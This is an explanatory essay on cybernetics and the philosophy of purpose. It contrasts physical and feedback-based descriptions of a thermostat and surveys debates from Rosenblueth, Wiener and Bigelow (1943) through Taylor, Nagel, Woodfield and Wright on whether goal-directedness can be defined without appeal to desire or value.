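# Physics, cybernetics and purpose: can physical or computational accounts capture choice and values?

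## How do physical and cybernetic descriptions of the same event differ?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It took shape in the 1940s around the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, the logician Walter Pitts and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, among others. They thought one theory could cover a steam engine's governor, a gun that tracks an aircraft and a person reaching for a glass, since in each case information about the distance from a goal guides the next movement. A physicist can describe the same governor, gun and arm by their states, the forces on them and the energy they exchange, without mentioning a goal. Scientists and philosophers still disagree about how the two descriptions fit together, and especially about whether descriptions of purposes, choices and values can be reduced to descriptions of matter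 and energy.

### One thermostat, described twice

Take a room with an electric heater. Call the room's temperature T and the outside temperature T_out. The heater delivers power P, the room leaks k watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and it takes C joules to warm the room by one degree. Then

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - k(T - T_{out})$$

which is bookkeeping: the heat the room stores equals the heat that comes in less the heat that leaks out. Suppose the heater gives 2 kW, the leak is 100 W per degree, C is a million joules per degree, and it is 5 °C outside. At 20 °C the room loses 1,500 W, so the heater has to run 75% of the time to keep up.

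The switch contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as it warms. Suppose it breaks the circuit at 20.5 °C and closes it again at 19.5 °C. With the heater on, the room gains a net 500 W and takes about 2,000 seconds to warm by that one degree. With the heater off, it loses 1,500 W and cools by the same amount in about 670 seconds, so the heater runs 75% of the time. If the outdoor temperature rises to 10 °C, the net gain and the loss are both 1,000 W, and the heater runs half the time.

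This is a physical description, an account of a system in terms of its physical state, governing laws and exchanges of energy. It is complete as a forecast, because anyone with these numbers can work out the room's temperature minute by minute. It includes 20 °C only as a fact about a piece of metal.

In the cybernetic description, 20 °C is the reference value, the temperature the system tends to hold. The error is the difference between this value and the actual temperature, and the correction is switching the heater on or off. The description includes no watts or metals, so it also fits a gas boiler with an electronic sensor, or a room twice the size. If someone opens a window and the heat leak rises to 125 W per degree, the heater runs 94% of the time instead of 75%, and the room stays at about 20 °C. The temperature also stays constant when the weather or the hardware varies.

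A heater with no thermostat, running steadily at 1,500 W, would also hold the room at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside. In steady weather, the two rooms would be hard to tell apart except for a half-degree wobble in the one with the thermostat. But if the outside temperature rose to 10 °C, the room without a thermostat would drift up to 25 °C. The cybernetic description therefore covers a range of circumstances, most of which do not occur on any given day. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, argued that this concern with possible behaviour distinguishes cybernetics. A cybernetician first asks for all the behaviours a machine could produce, and only then why it produces this one.

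The thermostat works by negative feedback, which uses the gap between the present state and a goal state to reduce that gap. It is negative because the correction opposes the deviation. When a microphone is too near its loudspeaker, the returning sound adds to the original and produces a howl. According to McCulloch and Pitts, in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* (1948), all such systems have a closed path, a time that a signal needs to go round it, and a gain, which is the size of the returning disturbance divided by its original size. The loop regulates only if the returning disturbance opposes the original change and the gain is below one. At a gain of one, the disturbance keeps circulating at the same size, and above one it grows until the system breaks or settles into a larger swing. A heating system that responds hours late can warm a room that is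 already too hot.

This engineering was not new. McCulloch and Pitts date the first machine of the kind to James Watt's governor of 1784, and the mathematics of its behaviour to an 1868 paper by James Clerk Maxwell, who was doing ordinary physics. The cyberneticians added the view that energy is irrelevant in such a loop and that what circulates is information.

Information here means a narrowing of possibilities. A message that picks out one of N equally likely alternatives carries log₂ N bits, so a letter of the alphabet carries at most 4.7 bits on average and the state of an on-off switch at most one. The average is lower when the alternatives are not equally likely. If someone knows only that the heater runs 75% of the time, learning whether it is on now gives them about 0.8 bits on average, compared with one bit if it ran 50% of the time.

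Ashby connects this to regulation with an exercise in which someone reads the temperatures of a room and a thermostatically controlled water bath on seven occasions. The room readings take six different values between 59 and 68 °F, while the bath readings take only two, 97 and 98 °F. Ashby concludes that a good regulator blocks the flow of information from the disturbances to the thing it protects. For example, if the people in an air-conditioned room can tell from its warmth that the day is getting hotter, the air conditioner is failing. In the heated room above, the information about the weather passes to the heater instead, and anyone with access to the electricity meter could work out the outside temperature from it.

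### Goals that act and goals that do not

Aristotle and his medieval followers would have found the cybernetic description natural, because they counted a thing's goal, or final cause, among its causes. In their view, the grown bird is the final cause of what happens in the egg. An explanation of an event by its goal or purpose is still called teleological, from the Greek *telos*, meaning "end".

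Physicists stopped explaining events by their purposes, or final causes, in the seventeenth century. According to McCulloch and Pitts, Thomas Aquinas had placed the highest purpose in a God who stood apart from nature, which left devout Christians free to study how bodies push one another. Their short history, written to introduce a theory, simplifies the motives, which were more mixed. Francis Bacon called the search for final causes barren, and René Descartes thought it presumptuous to guess at God's plans. Gottfried Leibniz kept final causes and thought them useful in optics, where a ray of light follows the easiest path.

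The success of explanation by differential equations probably mattered more than any of these arguments. As Rapoport (1969) explains in *The Impact of Cybernetics Ideas on Psychology*, a differential equation allows a family of possible courses, and the starting conditions determine which one occurs. Once the equation and the starting conditions are known, a goal adds nothing to the prediction. There is also an old puzzle about how a goal could be a cause at all, since it lies in the future and may never be reached. For example, an archer must have an aim even when the arrow misses the target.

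Biologists continued to appeal to goals for longer. Early in the twentieth century, Hans Driesch argued from an experiment on sea urchins that embryos obey goals. He cut a very young embryo in two, and each half grew into a complete animal, whereas he thought a mere mechanism would have produced two half-animals. Rapoport answers that a half on its own and a half joined to its twin have different starting conditions, so physics never predicted that they would develop alike. This refutes the argument against mechanism but doesn't address what had impressed Driesch, that different starting points led to the same end. The room with the thermostat likewise ends up near 20 °C whether it starts at 12 °C or 25 °C. The convergence follows from the physics, but to see it one has to compare the courses from different starting points instead of looking only at the one that occurred.

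Feedback also explains how a system can pursue a goal without the future affecting the present. As McCulloch and Pitts write, "The future does not operate to alter the present." In a thermostat, the room's current temperature bends the strip, and the reference value is fixed by how someone has already set the dial. In 1943, Wiener and two colleagues took the short further step of defining purpose itself as behaviour controlled by feedback.

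### What McCulloch thought physics could not state

In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a paper read in September 1952, McCulloch says that no empiricist expects men or machines to break natural law. But he argues that the physical sciences were not built to state, let alone solve, problems about adaptive, perceptive, thoughtful or communicative behaviour. *The Cybernetic Idealism of Warren McCulloch* (Weatherby, 2018) reports that he had put this more bluntly four years earlier, when he told a symposium of brain scientists that the world divides into mind and body and that physicists claim to study only body.

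The 1952 paper supports this with a distinction between signals, which are true or false, and noise, the random disturbance that any channel picks up, which is neither. McCulloch calls this distinction alien to physics, although designing a telephone line requires it. He doesn't directly discuss physical events in general, but the distinction extends easily to them, because the current in a wire has a strength and a duration but no truth value until someone or something takes it as a report.

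A thermostat illustrates the difference. When its contact closes, it signals that the room is below 19.5 °C. If a reading lamp next to the thermostat warms its temperature-sensing strip, the contact opens and the room goes cold. The signal is then false, though every atom in the lamp and the strip has obeyed the laws of physics. A complete physical record of these events would not identify the signal as a mistake.

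A physicist can state that the contact and the room temperature usually go together and that near a lamp they don't. Physics has dealt in correlations and probabilities since at least the nineteenth century, when it acquired a statistical theory of heat. But the physicist has no use for the word "false". The contact follows the strip's own temperature perfectly, so its position can be called false only if it ought to follow the room's temperature instead. That "ought" might come from the manufacturer, from the person who wants to be warm, or from the device itself, and McCulloch's distinction does not settle which. He has found something that physicists leave unsaid, but it is harder to determine whether they leave it unsaid because it is missing from the physical facts.

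### Explaining by what did not happen

Ashby illustrates the difference with a developing rabbit's egg. A physiologist asks why the egg changes at all, and explains the change by fats, enzymes and free energy. Ashby takes the energy for granted and asks why the egg becomes a rabbit and not a dog, a fish or a tumour. He writes that cybernetics "depends in no essential way on the laws of physics".

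That claim is too strong for real machines, because a cybernetic description can leave out energy only while there is plenty of it. The 2 kW heater can keep the room at most 20 degrees warmer than the outside, so when it is −5 °C outside, the heater runs continuously and the room stays at 15 °C.

In a 1967 essay, "Cybernetic Explanation", the anthropologist Gregory Bateson generalized Ashby's way of thinking into a theory of explanation. For Bateson, causal explanation is usually positive, while cybernetic explanation is always negative. A causal explanation might say that a billiard ball moved in a certain direction because another ball hit it at a certain angle. In a cybernetic explanation, one starts with everything that could have happened and looks for the restraints that prevented most of it. Bateson's model case is Darwin's theory, since natural selection explains the animals that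 exist by what removed the others. Similarly, if a monkey at a typewriter types sensible prose, one looks for whatever stops the wrong letters, in the monkey, in the machine or on the paper. Bateson likens the method to proof by *reductio ad absurdum*, which establishes a proposition by ruling out its alternatives.

Bateson saw a difficulty for negative explanation in that a person who can spell "many" does not seem to reject the letter K every time. He answers that choices are made at different levels. Someone who has rejected "few" and "several" in favour of "many" already has the whole word, and need not exclude wrong letters one by one. So even on Bateson's account, explaining a choice negatively at one level can leave something positive at the level below.

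In this scheme, the energy of a response need not come from whatever triggers it. A ball struck by another moves with energy from the impact, but a kicked dog reacts with energy from its own metabolism, and the kick only triggers the reaction. In a January 1970 lecture, Bateson concluded that something absent can therefore have effects. An unwritten letter can bring an angry reply, and an unfiled tax form can prompt the tax office to act, though neither supplies any energy.

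The examples are good, but they do not show that physics has left out a cause. An unfiled tax form has effects only where somebody is waiting for it. On the day after the deadline, a list in the tax office has no tick against one name. The missing tick is a physical state of the list, and ordinary causes lead from it to the angry letter. Unlike a study of the ink, the absence of the form explains why the same letter would have gone out if the list had been on a computer.

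Physics also explains by exclusion. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Constraint* credits Ashby with the remark that the cybernetician looks at what does not happen, but Ashby's own book extends the point to physics, observing that every law of nature is a constraint. Newton's law excludes nearly all the positions and velocities one could write down for the planets. Even an ordinary chair involves constraint, since its four legs have 24 degrees of freedom when separate and only six once joined. If Ashby is right, and it is hard to see how he could be wrong, then Bateson's contrast between positive physics and negative cybernetics fails as stated.

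Physical and cybernetic descriptions still differ in the kind of restraint they involve. In the monkey's case, Bateson expects to find a circuit that detects a mistake and removes it. Newton's law describes a planet's orbit, but no mechanism detects and corrects departures from it. Cybernetics studies restraints that some mechanism maintains, and that can therefore break down.

Even this needs care. Switch the heater off for good, and the equation becomes

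$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -\frac{k}{C}(T - T_{out})$$

in which the rate of change is proportional to a deviation and opposes it. Read carelessly, that is an error and a correction, with the outside temperature as the goal. Hardly anyone would describe a cooling room that way. The likeliest reason is that in the cooling room the deviation simply drains away, while in the room with a thermostat a slight bend in a strip of metal releases two kilowatts from somewhere else. That is Bateson's point about the dog. It is also a difference that a physicist can measure, which makes the border between the two descriptions less sharp than either he or McCulloch suggests.

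### What a bit costs

If information were entirely independent of physics, a being with enough of it could break physical laws. Maxwell imagined a creature with very sharp senses that operates a small gate between two chambers of gas, so that fast molecules collect on one side and slow ones on the other. One chamber heats up and the other cools down without anyone doing work. This would violate the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system (roughly, its disorder) does not fall. Rapoport reads the story as a very strong form of vitalism, because intelligence alone seems to get around a law of nature.

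Leo Szilard answered it in 1929 by reducing the problem to one molecule. Put the molecule in a cylinder in contact with surroundings at temperature T, slide a partition into the middle, and find out which half the molecule is in. That is one bit. Now let the molecule push the partition outwards until it has the whole cylinder again. A gas of one molecule has pressure kT/V, where k is now Boltzmann's constant and no longer the room's leak, so the work it does is

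$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{V'}\,dV' = kT \ln 2$$

Using one bit of knowledge, the demon has turned about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat into work at room temperature. If the second law holds, entropy must increase elsewhere to compensate, and Szilard argued that this happens when the demon finds out where the molecule is. Forty years later, Rapoport put the increase at k ln 2 for each bit used to bring about a change.

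Szilard had the right amount of entropy but attributed it to measurement rather than to erasing the record. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed why erasure produces heat. Resetting a one-bit store to 0, whatever it held before, turns two possible states into one. Ashby had described this merging in 1956 as the way any machine loses variety, without referring to thermodynamics. Landauer added that the store's entropy drops by k ln 2, so its surroundings must take up at least kT ln 2 as heat. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, then showed that the demon can in principle make its measurements without producing this heat. But its memory eventually fills up, and when the demon clears it, it gives back everything it had gained.

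Rapoport compares the formula to James Joule's discovery of how much work is equivalent to a given quantity of heat, and thinks it may matter more to philosophy, because information had always seemed to belong to mind and not to matter. This comparison overstates the formula's importance. Szilard and Landauer did link the two descriptions by showing that storing and clearing information requires a physical system that obeys the second law. But kT ln 2 is only the minimum energy dissipated in erasing a bit, and it is the same for every bit. A thermostat that erases one bit per heating cycle must dissipate at least 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules to do so, while its heater delivers four million joules in that cycle. The minimum is the same when the reading lamp has made the bit false. Physics therefore sets a minimum energy for erasing a given quantity of information, regardless of what the information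 is about or whether it is correct.

### What "two descriptions" can mean

People who say the thermostat has two descriptions may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

People who say the two descriptions differ may mean that their vocabularies differ. "Error", "signal" and "reference value" are not terms of physics, and each covers devices that a physicist would classify differently. The thermostat is enough to show this, and McCulloch's remark about what the physical sciences are built to state requires, strictly, no more than a difference in vocabulary. If only the vocabularies differ, it might still be possible to translate every sentence about a thermostat's errors into a long one about metal strips.

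A stronger claim is that any such translation would lose part of the explanation. On this view, "the heater came on because the room was too cold" contains information missing from even the most detailed account of one particular strip, because it would also hold with other boilers and sensors. Ashby's insistence that cybernetics has its own foundations suggests a similar view. Whether the claim succeeds depends on what counts as reducing one explanation to another, since physicists can also study whole families of cases, as the examples of Driesch's embryos and the cooling room show.

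The strongest claim is that the two descriptions are of different things, and that the cybernetic one describes something in the world besides matter and energy. The vitalists believed this about living things. Their belief had testable consequences, such as that no one could make an organic compound outside an organism, but Friedrich Wöhler made urea in 1828. Rapoport calls the history of vitalism one long retreat. McCulloch rejected any exception to natural law, and the thermostat gives no reason to look for one. It is less clear whether Bateson thought the descriptions were of different things. In the 1970 lecture he borrowed two Gnostic names from Carl Jung, *pleroma* for the world of forces and impacts and *creatura* for the world in which differences have effects. He calls them two worlds and then, more cautiously, two worlds of explanation.

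## Can purpose be defined as behaviour controlled by feedback?

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that purpose is a real feature of some behaviour, and that negative feedback accounts for it in a homing torpedo as well as in a person lifting a glass. Philosophers have disputed the paper's definition of purpose ever since, mostly by finding things that fit it but have no purpose, or that have a purpose but don't fit it.

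### Aiming at aircraft

The idea came out of anti-aircraft gunnery. By the start of the Second World War, aeroplanes flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of a shell, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. As Wiener explains in *Cybernetics* (1948), a pilot who sees a shell burst will swerve, but his movements are limited because too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious and a man under fire tends to fly as he was trained to. The plane's past path therefore holds some information about its future one, and Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a machine to extract it. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed.

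The mathematics also had to cover the person pointing the gun and the person flying the plane. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that voluntary movement depends on feedback. When someone decides to pick up a pencil, their nervous system receives continuous information about how far the hand still has to go. They don't decide which muscles to contract, and mostly don't know which muscles are involved.

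Engineers knew that such a loop can fail by correcting too hard. A ship's steering engine that reacts too sharply swings the rudder past its mark, then further past it on the other side, until the mechanism breaks down. If people steer their hands in the same way, there ought to be patients whose hands do this. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether there were any. He answered at once that doctors knew the condition well and called it purpose tremor, and that it often went with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The 1943 paper describes such a patient. At rest he shows no obvious trouble. When asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, he swings his hand wider and wider as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills.

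Simple arithmetic reproduces the swing. Let e(n) be the distance between the hand and its target after n corrections, and let each correction move the hand by g times the error. The error that remains is

$$e(n+1) = (1-g)\,e(n)$$

With g = 0.5, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25. With g = 1 it vanishes in one step. Between 1 and 2 the hand overshoots, but by less each time, and at exactly 2 it swings for ever between 1 and −1. With g = 2.5 the errors run 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375, like the swings of the patient's hand. Every one of those corrections goes in the right direction and is simply too large. (Here g measures a single correction, so its limit of 2 doesn't contradict the limit of 1 on the gain round a whole loop.)

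A delay makes the errors more likely to grow. Suppose the hand corrects the error it had one step ago, so that e(n+1) = e(n) − g e(n−1). With a g of 1.5, the errors shrink without the delay (1, −0.5, 0.25), but with it they run 1, 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.6. For the errors to die out, g must now be below 1 instead of below 2. Some of the corrections now arrive after the hand has crossed the target and push it further out. Rosenblueth and his colleagues had this in mind when they wrote that badly damped feedback turns from negative to positive at certain frequencies.

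The tremor is good evidence about how people carry out their purposes, because Wiener and Bigelow asked about it before they knew it existed. But the swinging hand alone doesn't show what the patient is trying to do, since the glass never reaches his mouth. His doctor knows because she asked him to drink.

### The classification

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" studies objects by their inputs and outputs, without examining their internal structure. It defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and then divides behaviour four times.

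"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive if it doesn't. A thrown stone is passive. The paper also classes a bird's soaring as passive, because the bird controls energy that stays in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. Other active behaviour is purposeless, or random. By this definition, not all machines are purposeful. People design roulette wheels to favour no result. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final position, and a gun can hit a target or go off at random. A target-seeking torpedo counts as intrinsically purposeful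 because heading for a goal is part of how it works.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* calls purposeful behaviour teleological only if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A frog's strike at a fly doesn't qualify, because it is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and out to the muscles. The paper classes this strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet a few lines earlier it says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses. In the broader sense, it includes the signal from the fly that sets off the frog's strike. In the narrower sense, it requires the behaviour to go on using such signals, which only teleological behaviour does.

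Teleological behaviour is predictive if the object heads for where its target will be. An amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to. So does a bloodhound on a trail, since smell gives it information about place but not about time. A cat runs to cut off a mouse, which takes one prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two, one for the target's path and one for the stone's, and shooting with a bow takes more. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that rats and dogs probably cannot manage the third or fourth order of prediction, and that this may be part of the gap between people and other mammals.

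Defining purpose as behaviour controlled by feedback is compatible with determinism. In the equation for the hand, each error determines the next, and the final state plays no part in the calculation. A homing torpedo obeys the same laws as a bullet, but it also has a feedback loop. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "teleology" to mean purpose controlled by feedback, and contrasts it with non-teleology rather than determinism.

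They also claimed that purposefulness, as they defined it, is "quite independent of causality". Nahas considers three readings of this claim and prefers one on which causes belong to the study of a thing's internal workings and purposes to the study of its outward behaviour. Nahas may well be right about what they meant, but the claim is still hard to accept, because control is a causal notion. If the torpedo's turns merely happened to match the ship's movements, nobody would say that the error controlled them. The argument about determinism doesn't depend on this stronger claim.

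### What counts as a goal

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague and that their definition of purposeful behaviour was largely meaningless in operational terms. Suppose a driver gets out of a car that is still in gear, and it rolls into a ditch. The car has supplied its own energy and ended up in a definite position relative to another object, so someone could interpret the ditch as its goal. A clock that stops for good just as a train leaves also fits the definition, because it has reached a definite correlation in time with another event. They exclude clocks on the grounds that there is no final condition toward which a clock's movement "strives", but the definition was supposed to explain striving.

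Requiring feedback does exclude the car, because nothing in the car responded to its distance from the ditch. If the ditch had been further to the left, the car would have missed it. The definition therefore depends almost entirely on the requirement that error control the behaviour. Error does not control the frog's strike, so the frog is purposeful only in the loose sense that also includes the car.

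"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defends the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action instead. It argues that a person who decides to drink selects a purpose, not a set of movements, and calls this a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. It adds that an experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex makes the arm move without setting off any purpose. This is plausible, but people know about their own decisions through introspection, and the paper's method was to study only what can be observed from outside.

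### The exchange of 1950

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, criticised the definitions one by one in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a perfectly still object among moving ones is behaving. The term "correlation" was also left undefined, though the account of a goal rests on it. Taylor doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in some human purpose. He also raised the example of a compass needle, which returns to north after any push.

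*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) quotes the reply in which Rosenblueth and Wiener concede that, although a compass needle's behaviour is passive, it is desirable to regard it as purposeful, with north as the goal. They therefore added a class of passive purposeful behaviour, which according to Nahas also included a weighted roulette wheel.

They conceded more than they seem to have noticed. In 1943 only active behaviour could be purposeful, which excluded anything that merely falls, rolls or swings back. Without that restriction, a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl counts as purposeful if the needle does. Von Glasersfeld thinks the compass was a misleading example from the start, because the external magnetic field alone determines where the needle comes to rest, as the wind does for a weathervane. A feedback mechanism, by contrast, compares what it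 senses with a reference value of its own.

The reply is stronger on whether a machine's purpose is its designer's. A weapon may hunt down people its designer never meant to harm, so the goal of its behaviour need not be the designer's. Rosenblueth and Wiener also describe a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down, and ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person drives the car or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. It makes no difference to the man, who would predict both cars' movements in the same way and jump at the same moment. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, opens with the passage about the car.

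The two had complained that Taylor offered no account of purpose, so he gave one in a rejoinder. On his account, behaviour is purposeful if the thing behaving desires some future object or state of affairs, believes that a certain course of behaviour will help to bring it about, and behaves in that way. The desire and the belief need not be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor said that Ducasse's 1926 paper *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* had suggested the analysis to him.

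On Taylor's analysis, the human driver has something that the guided car may lack. It also distinguishes a murderer from someone who only wants to frighten the man, whom an observer could confuse because both would steer the same course until the last second. Taylor noted that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do.

Taylor added that the cyberneticians' thesis was more than thirty years old. He found it, along with the examples of the thermostat and the governor, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) by the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, whom Wiener had known while studying as a graduate student at Harvard. The two views are not identical, however, because Perry started from a provisional definition of a purposeful action as one that occurs because it agrees with the agent's expectation. An expectation is closer to belief, as it figures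 in Taylor's account, than to a signal from a target.

Taylor is right about the drivers, but he explains purpose by desire, and a critic can fairly object that desire is most of what needed explaining. Many philosophers who took up the question over the next 25 years tried to explain purpose without appealing to desire.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

In 1959 Israel Scheffler, a philosopher at Harvard, raised two problems for these attempts. One is the problem of the missing goal object. A cat may crouch in front of a mousehole that has no mouse in it. The 1943 definition requires signals from the goal, but there is no mouse to give off any. The same problem arises for a torpedo fired into an empty sea, which has nothing to steer by, but not for a thermostat, whose goal is a temperature rather than an object.

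Dropping the requirement that the goal exist, or that the cat ever reach it, leads to the problem of multiple goals, because the cat's behaviour no longer determines what its goal is. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) takes a version of this problem from Scheffler's later book, in which crouching at the hole is equally consistent with waiting for a mouse and waiting for a bird. The same behaviour is also consistent with waiting for any of countless other things that never come out of the hole.

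### Persistence, varied means and independent variables

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, Richard Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 tried to define purpose by how a system behaves across a range of circumstances. Their accounts share two notions, plasticity and persistence. A system's behaviour is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if, within limits, the system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon, for example, reaches its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey moves. Neither definition mentions goals, and an observer can test for both properties.

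Sommerhoff described the pattern as a match between two effects of a common cause. When a gunner tracks an aircraft, for example, the aircraft's current position affects both where it will be in ten seconds and where the gunner points the gun, and the shell hits only if the two agree. The gunner's behaviour is directed at a hit if the two would also have agreed had the aircraft been in any of a range of other positions. Braithwaite focused on the range of circumstances itself, and considered an animal's behaviour more plastic the more varied the conditions under which it would still reach the outcome.

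The thermostat passes easily, since it brings the room to about 20 °C from 12 °C or 25 °C and makes up for an open window. The cat is a harder case because it may wait at a mousehole and catch nothing. On Braithwaite's account, people learn which outcomes an animal's behaviour is plastic about from past trials in which similar behaviour succeeded. Cats at mouseholes have caught mice before, so the account still covers a cat that fails one evening. It doesn't work for a goal that nothing ever reaches, such as turning lead into gold by boiling it, or for a machine that overshoots every time.

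In 1976 Andrew Woodfield saw that the analysis had to cover what the cat would do as well as what cats have done. If a mouse came out, the cat would pounce. But it would probably pounce on a small bird too, so there are still two goals. And a nervous cat might bolt at the sight of the mouse it had been waiting for. Adding that the circumstances must be suitable makes the definition circular if "suitable" means suitable for reaching the goal. Tugby concludes that the obvious formulations either meet counterexamples or become vacuous, and notes that philosophers had the same trouble with dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is fragile even though it wouldn't break if dropped. He suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property of a system, perhaps a kind of power, that no statement about what would happen can replace.

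The marble raises the opposite problem. Its behaviour is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any starting point on the side, and persistent, because it returns there after a push in any direction. Nagel admitted that if plasticity and persistence were enough, "well nigh all processes" would be goal-directed and the term would be superfluous. He therefore required the variables that govern the system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. The marble fails this requirement because its distance from the centre determines the force that pulls it back.

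Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, works through what this condition could mean:

- If two independent variables must affect the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the length of the band changes with the temperature, which has nothing to do with gravity.
- If there must be two independent restoring forces, a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob supplies the extra one.
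- If those forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum drops out, but so does the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90% water, in which the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.
- If the restoring forces must be independent of the disturbing ones, most real regulators fail, because a regulator works by matching one to the other.

In his last version, a response to criticism from Woodfield, Nagel permits the match if the system itself brings it about. If an engineer disconnects Watt's governor from the steam engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the governor's arms. Likewise, if someone cuts the thermostat's wire, the heater may be on or off at any temperature. Bedau answers that the marble's match also depends on a structure that someone can take apart, because if the bowl shatters, nothing pushes the marble back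 towards the centre. He concludes that no purely descriptive condition of this kind will work, and that the analyses fail because they leave out value.

His counterexample succeeds, but it doesn't show that every descriptive condition fails. In a thermostat, a small signal releases energy from another source. This distinguishes it from a room that merely cools, and also from the marble, which returns on the energy of the push. If purpose requires such a release, the marble, the compass and all the pendulums don't qualify, but the soaring bird can, because it controls energy it doesn't supply.

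Defining purpose as behaviour controlled by feedback would include the Sun. If the nuclear reactions in its core speed up, the core expands and cools, and the reactions slow down again. This keeps the Sun's output nearly steady. The Sun uses its own fuel, and a small change in temperature controls an enormous flow of energy. It would count as active and as controlled by negative feedback even under the strict terms of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), but hardly anyone would call that steady output its purpose.

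### Guidance from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock keep persistence and plasticity but look for their source in the surroundings. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), they hold that a goal-directed thing moves inside a much larger field that guides it. A torpedo moves through water filled with the noise of a ship, a bacterium swims in a gradient of food, and a dung beetle steers by the Milky Way to roll its ball straight away from the heap, where other beetles might steal it. The field explains persistence because a thing that strays is still inside it and can be redirected, and it explains plasticity because the thing can enter it at any point.

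They argue that internal mechanisms cannot be the full explanation, because the mechanisms in a sunflower contain no information about where the sun is. That is true, and it explains how guidance reaches the flower, but it doesn't explain the goal. A beetle could use the same stars to roll its ball in any direction, so the choice of direction depends on something else. Similarly, the air around a thermostat bends the metal strip, but the dial setting makes 20 °C the goal.

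The marble is in a gravitational field wherever it goes. McShea and Babcock reject the assumption that teleology is all or nothing, so they could say the marble is slightly goal-directed, but this would include much that Nagel was trying to keep out. The absent mouse, however, produces no field to guide the cat. For wants and intentions, McShea and Babcock turn to fields in the nervous system, which puts the guidance back inside the animal.

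### Behaviour that occurs because it works

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that behaviour is for the sake of a goal if it tends to bring the goal about and occurs because it tends to do so. This makes the behaviour's history relevant. Cats crouch at mouseholes because crouching there has tended to produce mice, either for their ancestors or for themselves. A cat crouching at an empty hole is still after mice, because this kind of behaviour tends to produce them. It isn't after the bird, because catching birds isn't why cats crouch at mouseholes. The definition also excludes the marble and the Sun. The marble rolls because of its weight and the slope, not because rolling takes it to the bottom.

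On this account, the thermostat has a goal only through its makers, who connected the strip to the heater because that arrangement tends to keep a room at a set temperature. An identical device that came together by accident in a scrapyard would regulate a room just as well but have no goal. Some readers will accept this, but Tugby reports that philosophers in Nagel's tradition tend not to, because they want goal-directedness to be a present property of the system, whatever its origin.

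Wright's formula also fails when an action cannot achieve its goal. People who dance to bring rain are dancing for the sake of rain, although dancing has no tendency to produce it. Christopher Boorse published a converse case in 1976, in which a laboratory hose springs a leak and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak continues because it releases gas, which fits the formula, but releasing gas is not the leak's purpose.

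### A goal inside the system

Woodfield concluded that having a goal requires an inner state. An animal acts in order to reach a goal if it acts because it wants the goal and believes that the action will lead there. In simpler animals and machines, an internal state sufficiently like a want may take its place. On this account, the cat has a goal because it wants a mouse and thinks there is one in the hole. The rain dancers also have a goal, but the marble doesn't, because it has no such state. The thermostat is harder to classify. Its setting stays the same while the room changes and helps to determine what the heater does, somewhat as a want would, and the bend of the strip is a little like a belief about the room. Whether the thermostat has a goal depends on how close the likeness must be, which Woodfield's analysis doesn't specify.

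It is essentially Taylor's view of 1950 extended to include machines, and it faces the same objection, that it explains one purposive notion by another. But a defender of feedback can place the goal inside the system without mentioning wants. Von Glasersfeld follows the control theorist William Powers, who held that a feedback system acts to keep what it senses in agreement with a reference it already contains. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin takes the same approach to living things, describing organisms as collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs.

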